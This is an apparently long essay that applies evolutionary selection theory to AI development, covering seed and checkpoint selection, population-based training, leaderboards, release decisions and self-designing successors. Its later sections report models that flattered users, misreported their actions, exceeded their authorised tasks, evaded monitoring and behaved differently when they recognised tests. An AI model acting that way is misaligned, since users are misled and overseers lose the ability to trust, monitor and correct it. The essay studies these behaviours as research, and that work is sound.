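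Goodnight and colleagues count the second case, soft selection, as group selection because an individual's fitness depends on the group it belongs to, as *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (2021) notes. The paper rejects this view because the trait makes no difference to how the group as a whole does. It argues that contextual analysis and the Price equation disagree because they assume different causes. Contextual analysis assumes that a trait has the same direct effect on its bearer in every group, while the Price equation assumes that the trait affects how well its bearer competes against other members of the group. *Causal models of multilevel selection* (Thies 2022) describes this as a difference in the arena of individual selection, which is the whole population in contextual analysis and the group in the Price equation.

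Water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds and streams, show why it is difficult to choose between contextual analysis and the Price equation. Aggressive males get more matings, but females leave patches where males harass them, so every male there has fewer mates. Researchers used contextual analysis to separate the two effects. *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* argues that the Price equation may fit better, because the males on a patch probably compete for the females who remain. If timid males mated less often wherever they lived, contextual analysis would be the right choice.

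Observation alone may not settle such questions, since different causes can produce identical data. The figures for the fixed budget would also arise if there were no budget limit but customers gave cautious developers a bonus that exactly offset the cost of caution. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by hiding from customers which developers were cautious. The bonus would then disappear, while competition for a fixed budget would continue as before.

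Both methods also depend on a sensible choice of groups. Lehtonen points out that dividing an unstructured population into arbitrary groups can still produce a non-zero between-group term. Sorting AI models by the first letter of their names would usually produce one too. A non-zero between-country term is therefore not enough to show that countries matter. One would also need evidence that something about the country, such as its rules or chip supply, affects how its models fare.

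### What the 2026 review counted

Biologists have argued for decades about whether selection between groups matters in nature. Marín and colleagues (2026), in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, tried to advance the debate by counting studies. They began with 2,950 articles that mentioned multilevel or group selection and removed those on unrelated subjects, those without empirical results and those that only called such selection possible. This left 248 articles, and a further search added 32. Of these 280 articles, 180 report laboratory experiments and 100 report work in natural populations.

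The count is weaker evidence about which level dominates than the title might suggest, because Marín and colleagues counted a study as support if it explicitly measured selection at more than one level, even if the group level was weaker. They extracted regression coefficients from 21 studies that used contextual analysis in natural populations. Selection at the two levels acted in the same direction in some of these studies and in opposite directions in others. They list ten studies in which selection was stronger on individuals than on groups, and conclude that researchers must judge each case separately.

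The way they chose the studies also limits what the total can show. They expect that journals were more likely to publish positive results, and they removed many of the doubtful cases by dropping articles that called group selection only possible. The total therefore cannot show how often group selection occurs in nature. It also can't settle the dispute over methods, because a study using contextual analysis may detect group selection where one using the Price equation would not.

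Individual experiments better show what selection between groups can achieve. In one described in the review, Craig and Muir bred hens by choosing the most productive cages instead of the most productive birds. Hens in shared cages often peck each other to death, but mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as for hens housed alone. Egg production per hen rose from 91 to 237. The breeders decided which cages reproduced, so the experiment shows how strong selection between groups can be when people impose it deliberately. It doesn't show that competition without such control would have the same effect.

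The review contains no direct evidence about AI developers. Its main search excluded computer science, engineering and business, and most of the studies it found concern animals, plants and microbes.

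## Selecting seeds and checkpoints within training

Training runs are the easiest units in the hierarchy to study because researchers can train the same small model many times and compare the results. These experiments show how much runs differ and how easily a test score can mislead someone choosing among them.

### How engineers choose among runs

Engineers start several runs that differ in their seeds or in settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They can also split a single run into branches later. Software saves checkpoints at regular intervals. The engineers score these on a validation set of tasks that they keep out of training. They then continue from the best checkpoint or average the weights of several good ones. A careful team then measures the chosen model again on a separate test set.

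Ten full runs use ten times as much compute as one, so a developer whose largest run takes up most of its computing power cannot finish ten copies of it and choose among them. The developer can instead split only the last 5% of the run into ten branches, which raises the compute used by 45%. It can also do a hundred pilot runs, each a thousandth of the size of the full run, which together use a tenth as much compute as the full run.

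Choosing among runs is more common in fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a little more training, and in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, trained eight copies of a model with four billion weights by reinforcement learning. This took 2,112 chip-hours, whereas pre-training a frontier model takes millions. Cost matters even for small models, though. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, note that researchers studying the safety of fine-tuned models usually run each experiment only once.

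### The winner's curse

The run with the highest score is usually both good and lucky, so its score tends to overstate how good it is, an effect called the winner's curse. If the true scores of ten independent seeds have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test adds random error of the same size, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. The best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears about 2.2 points better than the average run. Half of the variance in the measured scores is error, so on average half of the winner's lead is also error, and its true lead is only about 1.1 points.

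If true scores and errors are both normally distributed, the general rule is:

expected true lead = measured lead × true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

A longer test reduces the problem. With four times as many questions, the error's standard deviation falls to 0.5, and the winner looks 1.7 points better but is actually 1.4 points better. Retesting the winner on new questions corrects the estimate of its lead but does not make it a better choice.

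Models differ in how much of the variation between seeds reflects real differences in performance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For the smaller size, test error varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of the true differences was 0.21 points, so only about 7% of the variance was real. Picking the best seed was therefore almost pointless, and the top 15% of seeds on the validation set beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test set. For the larger size, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so about 86% of the variance was real and picking the best seed was worthwhile.

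Neighbouring checkpoints of one run vary less than separate seeds. Each checkpoint is the previous one after a little more training, so neighbours share nearly everything the run has learned, whereas separate seeds follow different paths from the start. If ten neighbouring checkpoints have true scores that correlate at 0.9, with the same test error as before, the one with the highest measured score appears 1.6 points above their average but is only 0.15 points better. An engineer who picks the highest point on a jagged validation curve is therefore mostly selecting for favourable test error. Checkpoints from early and late in a run can differ much more, because training has changed the model in between.

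The winner's curse also affects the choice between training recipes. A team that runs each of two recipes once may keep the one that had the luckier seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had compared recipes this way. When the researchers later varied only the seed, the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that people usually report. In *LODESTAR* (2026), a paper about a method for answering questions from retrieved documents, repeating a run with the same seed changed the score by 0.0010, while scores from three data seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0054. The paper's detailed tests use the median of the three runs instead of the best, which avoids the winner's curse.

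### What differs between runs that score alike

Runs with nearly equal scores can still behave very differently on tasks outside the test. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. On ordinary sentences, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Other pairs swapped subject and object, so a model had to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these pairs, scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The runs that failed seem to have relied on a shortcut, treating a sentence as implied whenever all its words appeared in the first one. This shortcut lowers accuracy only slightly on ordinary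 sentences, so the standard test did not reveal it.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in several other fields. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. These models may still perform differently on other data. Across 50 runs of an image classifier, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on normal photographs and 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones. Ten versions of a classifier for eye disease differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

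Their language experiment used five separately pre-trained copies of BERT, each fine-tuned 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. They differed much more in how strongly they associated occupations with gender. The correlation between a model's associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

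These models are old and tiny by current standards, and evidence on larger ones is mixed. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 pre-training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Most runs developed very similarly, with some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much predictions of the next word or word fragment differ between models trained from different seeds. The predictions first become more alike, then diverge sharply and later slowly reconverge. Larger models reconverge faster, and smaller ones never reconverge.

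If that trend continues, seeds may matter less for word prediction in frontier models, but this may not hold for other behaviour. The larger BERT varied more between fine-tuning runs than the smaller one, and D'Amour and colleagues still found underspecification in an image model with far more pre-training data.

#### Safety-relevant behaviour

Most of the direct evidence on safety comes from fine-tuning. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), earlier studies compared how refusal of harmful requests works within one training run or across different models, but never across runs that used the same data recipe.

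Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless sets of instructions, using five seeds for each combination, and then gave the models 440 harmful requests. Fine-tuning made the models comply more often in all four combinations, so the seed affected how much compliance rose but not whether it rose. In the most extreme case, one model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this spread comes from randomness in how the models generated their answers, since repeated tests of the same model also gave different results.

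Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each. Two models became misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. For each seed, they compared a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the two versions on a ten-point alignment scale was 0.99 with one seed (not statistically significant) and 2.06 with the other. A developer who had tried only the seed with the smaller gap might have concluded that the training was safe. But two seeds are too few to estimate the spread, and labeling results "significant" or "not significant" exaggerates the difference between some pairs of seeds.

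The choice of checkpoint also mattered. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. The right moment to stop varied, even for the same model. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, out of about 40. Engineers would therefore have to test each run for misalignment instead of fixing a stopping point in advance.

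Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if it was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart, so their test could have missed a small difference. Selection among checkpoints also works only if some checkpoint has both desired traits. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead, misalignment appeared early, and no checkpoint avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

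### Population-based training

Choosing among finished runs happens once. In population-based training, the choice recurs throughout training, and the losers copy the winners. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. One common version works as follows:

1. Several runs train in parallel by gradient descent, each with its own settings.
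2. After a set number of steps, the software scores and ranks the runs.
3. A run in the bottom 20% discards its weights and settings and copies those of a random run in the top 20%.
4. The software multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions. The copies also inherit everything their parent has learned, which biological offspring do not.

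Jaderberg and colleagues used populations of 10 to 80 runs. With 40 runs on a set of three-dimensional games, copying raised the best agent's average from 93% to 106% of human performance. Copying only the weights or only the settings helped less than copying both. They published family trees for two experiments, and in both, all the final models descended from one initial model. This alone does not show that the ancestor was better, because a population that copied members at random would also eventually descend from a single member.

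Population-based training can favor short-term gains over the final result. Lowering the learning rate often improves a model's score immediately, but keeping it high for longer can lead to a better final model. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) explains that the method copies whichever run is currently ahead, so it can produce a worse model than a good hand-tuned schedule.

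Xu and colleagues tested a version of the method on a current language model. They compared eight runs that could copy each other with eight independent runs, using the same amount of computing power. The table gives the percentage of logic puzzles the models solved late in training, on a test set that was not used in the copying.

| Initial settings | Method | Average of eight runs | Best run on validation | Worst run on validation |
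|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | Independent runs | 75.4 | 78.0 | 73.0 |
| Well tuned | Copying | 77.6 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Poor | Independent runs | 40.9 | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| Poor | Copying | 76.4 | 76.7 | 75.8 |

With well-tuned settings, copying raised the average but barely improved the best run, so a developer who needs only one model would have done about as well by picking the best of the eight independent runs. With poor settings, even the best independent run was bad, and copying added 31 points. Copying without changing the settings reached an average of 70.1, so most of the improvement came from spreading the better runs and the rest from changing the settings. Because runs that copy each other are not independent, each copying population is closer to one observation than to eight.

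Inherited settings explain only part of the gain. On another benchmark, Xu and colleagues took the typical settings from the end of a copying experiment and used them to train eight new models from scratch. These did better than models with the original settings but worse than the copying population. The new models had the later settings but not the weights that the population had built up under earlier ones.

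Copying also reduces the variation that selection depends on. With well-tuned settings, it shrank the gap between the best and worst runs from 5.0 points to 1.1. Xu and colleagues therefore let a run copy another only if it ranks in the bottom quarter and trails the leader by a wide margin. The margin also gives some protection against the winner's curse, because small differences in noisy scores do not trigger copying.

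### Merging models

Model merging combines several trained models into one, most simply by averaging each weight across them. It resembles biological recombination because the result has more than one parent. Merging works best for models with a recent common ancestor, such as fine-tuned versions of one pre-trained model. Models trained from different random weights may use different parts of the network for the same function, so averaging their weights usually destroys what both have learned.

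Models that share a common ancestor may still merge poorly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) discusses a later analysis of the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues, which found that the models that used syntax and the models that relied on shared words lay in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Averaging two models from different basins can therefore produce a model with higher loss than either. Merging is easiest among models that already solve the task in the same way, which limits how much new variety it can create.

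Simple averaging also differs from sexual reproduction in how it affects variation. If merging averages a trait as well as the weights, and models pair up at random, one round halves the trait's variance. Genes do not blend, because offspring inherit each copy whole. Xu and colleagues' procedure treats settings more like genes. When one run copies another, each setting comes from either run with equal probability, while all the weights come from the better run.

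### Units, turnover, inheritance and the tie to success

The processes differ most in what they pass on.

| Process | What the next round inherits | Sorting or inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best finished run, then starting again from random weights | Nothing from the winning seed | One round of sorting |
| Continuing from the best checkpoint | Its weights | One round of sorting, whose result the next training stage inherits |
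| Choosing a recipe in pilot runs | Settings and data mix, without weights | Inheritance over as many rounds as engineers run |
| Population-based training | Weights and settings | Inheritance over many rounds |
| Merging | A blend of several models' weights | Inheritance, cumulative only if merged models become parents again |

The experiments on current language models used between two and ten seeds per model, while those on BERT used 100 or even 1,000. Developers rarely publish how many full-scale pre-training runs they start or abandon. Because these runs are expensive, developers probably start very few of them and many more pilot and fine-tuning runs.

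Selection among seeds and checkpoints can be very fast. In a translation experiment by Jaderberg and colleagues, each run could copy another every 2,000 steps, which allowed up to 200 rounds of selection within one training run. Xu and colleagues' eight runs finished in under three days of training time on most tasks. But selection among full pre-training runs can happen only about once per new model.

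Models inherit traits from earlier stages of training through their weights, but imperfectly. In D'Amour and colleagues' BERT experiment, models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained checkpoint resembled each other in their gender associations. The reported statistics imply that differences between the five checkpoints accounted for roughly 30% of the variance and that the rest arose during fine-tuning, though five checkpoints are too few for a precise estimate.

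In this kind of selection, success means a high validation score, which is often only weakly correlated with traits it does not measure. Among the BERT models, the rank correlation between accuracy and gender association was 0.21 on the sentence task and 0.08 on a pronoun task. At a correlation of 0.21, choosing the most accurate of ten models would shift the trait by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, much less than the chance differences between seeds. For such a trait, choosing the top-scoring model is mostly drift, because the developer keeps one value from a wide range almost at random. Every model built from those weights starts with that value.

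The correlation can be stronger for other traits. In the insecure-code experiments, Schreiber and Goldstein found almost no correlation between progress on the coding task and loss of alignment (0.07 on average), but a correlation of 0.62 between that progress and loss of truthfulness. Engineers can also create a correlation by adding a safety test to the validation score. They can then control how strongly the choice depends on the safety trait, within limits set by test noise and how much the runs differ.

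## Selecting among candidate models inside a developer

After choosing among runs and checkpoints, a developer usually has several finished models and must decide which to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that these candidates tend to be about equally good overall but excel at different tasks because their later training differed. The choice is therefore a compromise, and one clear signal in a candidate's favour can decide it.

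### From finished candidates to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT:

1. Automated tests measure skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation.
2. Experienced staff talk to the candidate and judge whether it behaves as the company intends.
3. Safety tests check mainly whether malicious users could get harmful help from it. For the most capable models, they also cover cyberattacks and biological weapons.
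4. A small number of users try the candidate in an A/B test, which compares how two groups of users respond to two versions. OpenAI looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
5. The company weighs the results and decides whether to launch.

Some of these steps rank candidates, while others only set a minimum standard, which usually selects less strongly. For a normally distributed trait, rejecting the worst tenth of candidates raises the average of the rest by only 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 for picking the best of ten. A minimum standard would have to exclude about 85% of candidates to match that. So a developer that ranks candidates by user appeal and only requires acceptable honesty will select mostly for appeal, unless most candidates fail the honesty test. The standard can still have a large effect if engineers retrain candidates until they pass.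 In the Price equation, that improvement belongs to the transmission term.

A developer may release a model despite a worrying safety result. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. The company called the decline serious but still released the model.

After release, the developer still influences how many people use a model, so high usage is only partly a sign that users prefer it. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, the company automatically moves business and education customers to its newest models and lets them keep selected older ones only for a transition period. Developers also influence usage through price. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*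 (2026) reports that the smaller Sol costs a quarter as much per token (a word or word fragment) as Astra.

The developer can also restore the previous version, retire a model, or use its weights or outputs to build a successor. OpenAI trains its models partly on ideal responses that existing models wrote, so a model can influence its successors even if nobody reuses its weights.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

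Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

Singh and colleagues examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site let a few developers test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

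The paper estimates the advantage by simulation because the private variants' scores were unavailable. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but its main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. These figures are hard to reconcile. If scores are normally distributed, the first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants and the second about 27.

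In an experiment on the real site, the researchers submitted two variants of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which its developer, Cohere, had considered for release. The variants scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. Two variants would differ by 38 points on average if the standard deviation were about 34, which is closer to the smaller estimate, though one pair is weak evidence.

The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a smaller model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. This gap can only be due to chance, yet four other models ranked between the copies. If the reported margins of error are 95% intervals, the random error in each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would appear about 22 points better than it is, which is another case of the winner's curse. Private testing can therefore improve a developer's ranking without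 improving its model. It changes what users get only if the variants differ in quality and the developer releases the winner. Singh and colleagues note that the site did not guarantee that the public version matched the one on the leaderboard.

Developers can also train on data from the site. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Voters' tastes can therefore shape models through training as well as through the choice among variants. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. However, the experiments with Cohere's own models do not depend on guesses about competitors.

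### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

The sycophancy probably came from training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward in reinforcement learning. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately could not reveal this effect.

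The release process then failed to reject the result. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to check their impression. The company launched the update because users responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

User approval had affected the update twice, first as part of the training reward and then in the A/B test. A model trained to win approval tends to do well when users rate it, so the A/B test was a poor check on this fault. The test also covered too short a period. Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

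The update conflicted with OpenAI's stated aims. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document setting out how the company's models should behave has a section against sycophancy. But a written aim affects which candidate is released only if some step in the release process tests for it or a manager gives it weight.

Wider use soon exposed the problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It also changed its release criteria, promising to add sycophancy tests and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even if A/B results were good. Until then, it had used tests of deception and hallucination mostly to track progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report from September, lists several tests of whether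 the model deceives users and obeys restrictions, as well as alignment evaluations by two outside organisations.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the difference between release and reproduction

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out long tasks with little supervision, because of alignment problems. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

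The model had improved in another respect, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that it was less prone to "laziness", or slacking off when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised actions. OpenAI's pause in training that month followed an incident with a different model. A release process that ranked candidates only by how many tasks they finished might well have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra.

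OpenAI did not abandon every model numbered 6.1. Newsroom America compares the prices of GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the latter was evidently already on sale. On 26 October, OpenAI also published a safety report on a third model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The shared number does not show how closely the three models are related, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was choosing among closely related models or separately built ones.

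GPT-6.1 Astra may still have descendants that the public uses, even though OpenAI shelved it before the public could use it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the base and give it more reinforcement learning for future GPT-6 models.

Conversely, a popular model can leave no descendants if its developer builds the next model from a new base and trains it on none of the old model's outputs. Release and reproduction are therefore separate kinds of success, and either can be a poor predictor of the other.

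A developer may release one candidate model and build its next model from another. Suppose candidate X exceeds its permissions in 2% of tests and candidate Y in 6%. The developer releases only X, but it builds its next model from Y because Y is more capable. Further training reduces the new model's rate to 3%, which is still higher than X's.

| | X | Y | Average of X and Y | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
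| Released? | Yes | No | | Yes |
| Number of successors | 0 | 1 | | |
| Exceeds its permissions | 2% | 6% | 4% | 3% |

If fitness is measured by successors, selection raises the average by 2 points, from 4% to 6%, because only Y has a successor. Redesign then lowers it by 3 points, for a net fall of 1 point. Users, however, see a rise from 2% to 3% because they never used Y. The developer could truthfully say that it had rejected the less obedient candidate, even though selection among potential parents had favoured that candidate.

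It isn't clear whether this happened with Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) gives no details of the base OpenAI used. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.1 Astra had a similar fault, in that it reported its actions inaccurately. GPT-6.2 Astra may have inherited the tendency, or similar training may have produced it again.

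### Retirement and users' attachment to GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users objected, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers got the model back. Some users had grown attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), and it was known for its eagerness to please. OpenAI (2026) says these users preferred its warmth and conversational style and needed more time to move their creative work to another model.

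OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. It explained that most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could select a model. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would be half a million people.

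Users' attachment to GPT-4o kept the model in ChatGPT for about six more months. A protest gives more influence to the users who care most, whereas an A/B test averages the reactions of everyone in the sample, including people with only a mild preference. In this case, the users who cared most were also paying customers.

User attachment acts as selection on which models stay available, and it also affected later models. OpenAI says the feedback about GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more personality and let users adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. GPT-4o's style could therefore spread even if neither successor used its weights. Whether this influence counts as selection depends on how one defines descent. If GPT-5.2 descends only from GPT-5, its added warmth is redesign and belongs in the transmission term. If GPT-4o is also a partial ancestor, some of the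 change is selection.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT without deleting its weights. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the model would remain available through the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. GPT-5.1 also remained available through the API when it left ChatGPT in March 2026. A developer can bring a model back or train a successor from it only if it keeps the weights. After deleting them, it could still train on the model's earlier outputs.

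### Why the strength of selection is unknown

Comparing the released models' average for a trait with the average for all candidates shows how strongly the release process selects for that trait. Suppose that four candidates deceive users in 2%, 3%, 4% and 7% of tests, and the developer rejects the last one. The average falls from 4% to 3%, so selection has lowered deception by 1 percentage point. If the developer publishes results only for the three released models, outsiders can calculate the 3% but not the 4%, and they can't tell from those results whether a fourth candidate existed.

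Developers rarely publish results for candidates they reject. GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, because the press accounts describe its faults but not how often they occurred. One known rejection also doesn't show how many candidates OpenAI considered or how many it rejected for other reasons, such as cost. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private variants only because the variants appeared on a public website, and even then the researchers couldn't see the scores.

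The test results could also mislead the developer itself. Thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, choosing the candidate with the best results may do little to improve behaviour in ordinary use.

### Candidate numbers, turnover, inheritance and the tie to success

The only count of candidates comes from the leaderboard, where developers had between one and 43 private variants in early 2025. Many of these variants were probably closely related. Developers do not publish how many candidates reach a final release decision, but the number is probably much smaller.

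Developers update or replace their models every few weeks or months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra after eleven weeks. Older models can stay in use longer; GPT-5 was available in ChatGPT for about six months. A rollback can be much faster, as with the sycophantic update.

Inheritance can be strong when a developer trains the same base model further, because the successor starts with all of the base model's weights. It is weaker when an old model serves as a teacher, and weaker still when only the old model's style or feedback from its users carries over. Since developers seldom say which of these methods they used, outsiders often can't tell how much a new model inherited or from which predecessor.

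How much a trait affects a candidate's success depends on what the release process measures. User appeal has a direct effect, since A/B tests and leaderboards measure it and developers also train on the results. Sycophancy had no release test of its own in April 2025, but selecting for appeal also favored it. Shortcomings in honesty about completed work and respect for permissions were enough to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. But among candidates that pass such tests, a more honest one has an advantage only if the developer also ranks them by honesty, or if users notice its honesty and prefer it.

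## Selection across model generations when AI designs its successors

AI systems now write much of the code that developers use to build new models, so a model can influence how its successors differ from it. Organisms have no such influence over their offspring's mutations, and the standard mathematics of evolution leaves it out.

### What a successor inherits

| What the developer reuses | What passes to the successor | What it can lose |
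|---|---|---|
| Weights, by training them further | Everything the old model learned | Whatever later training overwrites |
| The old model's predictions (distillation) | Its behaviour on the texts used for teaching | Behaviour that those texts don't bring out |
| Text the old model wrote (synthetic data) | Its common patterns, style and mistakes | Rare knowledge, unless the developer adds human-written text |
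| Code, data and training recipes | A method of building models | Skills that training doesn't recreate |

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, measured how much is lost when one model is distilled into another. He started with a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, as the parent. He then trained a "child" of the same design, starting from random weights, to match the parent's next-token probabilities on text the parent had written. After 2 billion tokens, the child had about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing on seven benchmarks. It kept more of the facts the parent was most confident about than of other facts.

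The training also included regular practice on one computer program, which the child learned to reproduce almost perfectly. Distillation can therefore reliably pass on a chosen behaviour while losing much else. A large developer would lose less, since Hintze used only one graphics chip for a few days, whereas the parent had originally trained on 36 trillion tokens.

Recipes also spread between companies. Dalla Riva gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which many laboratories now use. He compares this to horizontal transfer, as when bacteria pick up genes from unrelated bacteria. A model's ancestors may therefore include models from several developers.

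### When population theory applies to lineages

Dalla Riva, who treats whole models and their lineages as the units of evolution, gives four conditions for them to form a Darwinian population:

1. Successors inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, architecture, data or recipe.
2. Lineages differ in which distinctions about the world their models preserve, and these differences arise through inherited changes.
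3. A model that does better in deployment is more likely to become a parent.
4. Deployment success depends on how the whole model performs across its tasks.

We can predict how a population of models that design their successors will evolve only if tasks are stable and parents are chosen in proportion to their success. A model's success must also not depend on which other models exist, and a successor's traits must depend on its parent's traits but not on earlier history. Under these conditions, selection favours models that preserve the distinctions their tasks require, although the population can only reach designs that inherited changes can produce. In Dalla Riva's experiments with tiny language models, this selection was weak but persistent.

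Some departures from these assumptions, such as deliberate engineering and borrowing between laboratories, can speed up the search without changing its result. The result can change if success depends strongly on rivals, if tasks change quickly or if engineers change the objective. All three seem common in the AI market. A good coding model earns less when nine others already exist, users keep finding new tasks, and OpenAI rewrote its release criteria after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The four basic conditions fit commercial AI reasonably well, but the predictions hold at best for short periods.

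### Harris's tree of programs

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, replaces random mutation with design. Program m produces program n as its successor with probability Qₙₘ. Humans don't control these probabilities, which follow from how the program runs. They control the program's fitness fₘ, the amount of computing power they allocate to its descendants. If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then

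yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, so a population can return to earlier types and settle into a stable mix. But an AI that designs its successor might produce one that has little in common with itself. Harris therefore assumes that no program ever recurs, so the possible programs form a tree that branches from the first one.

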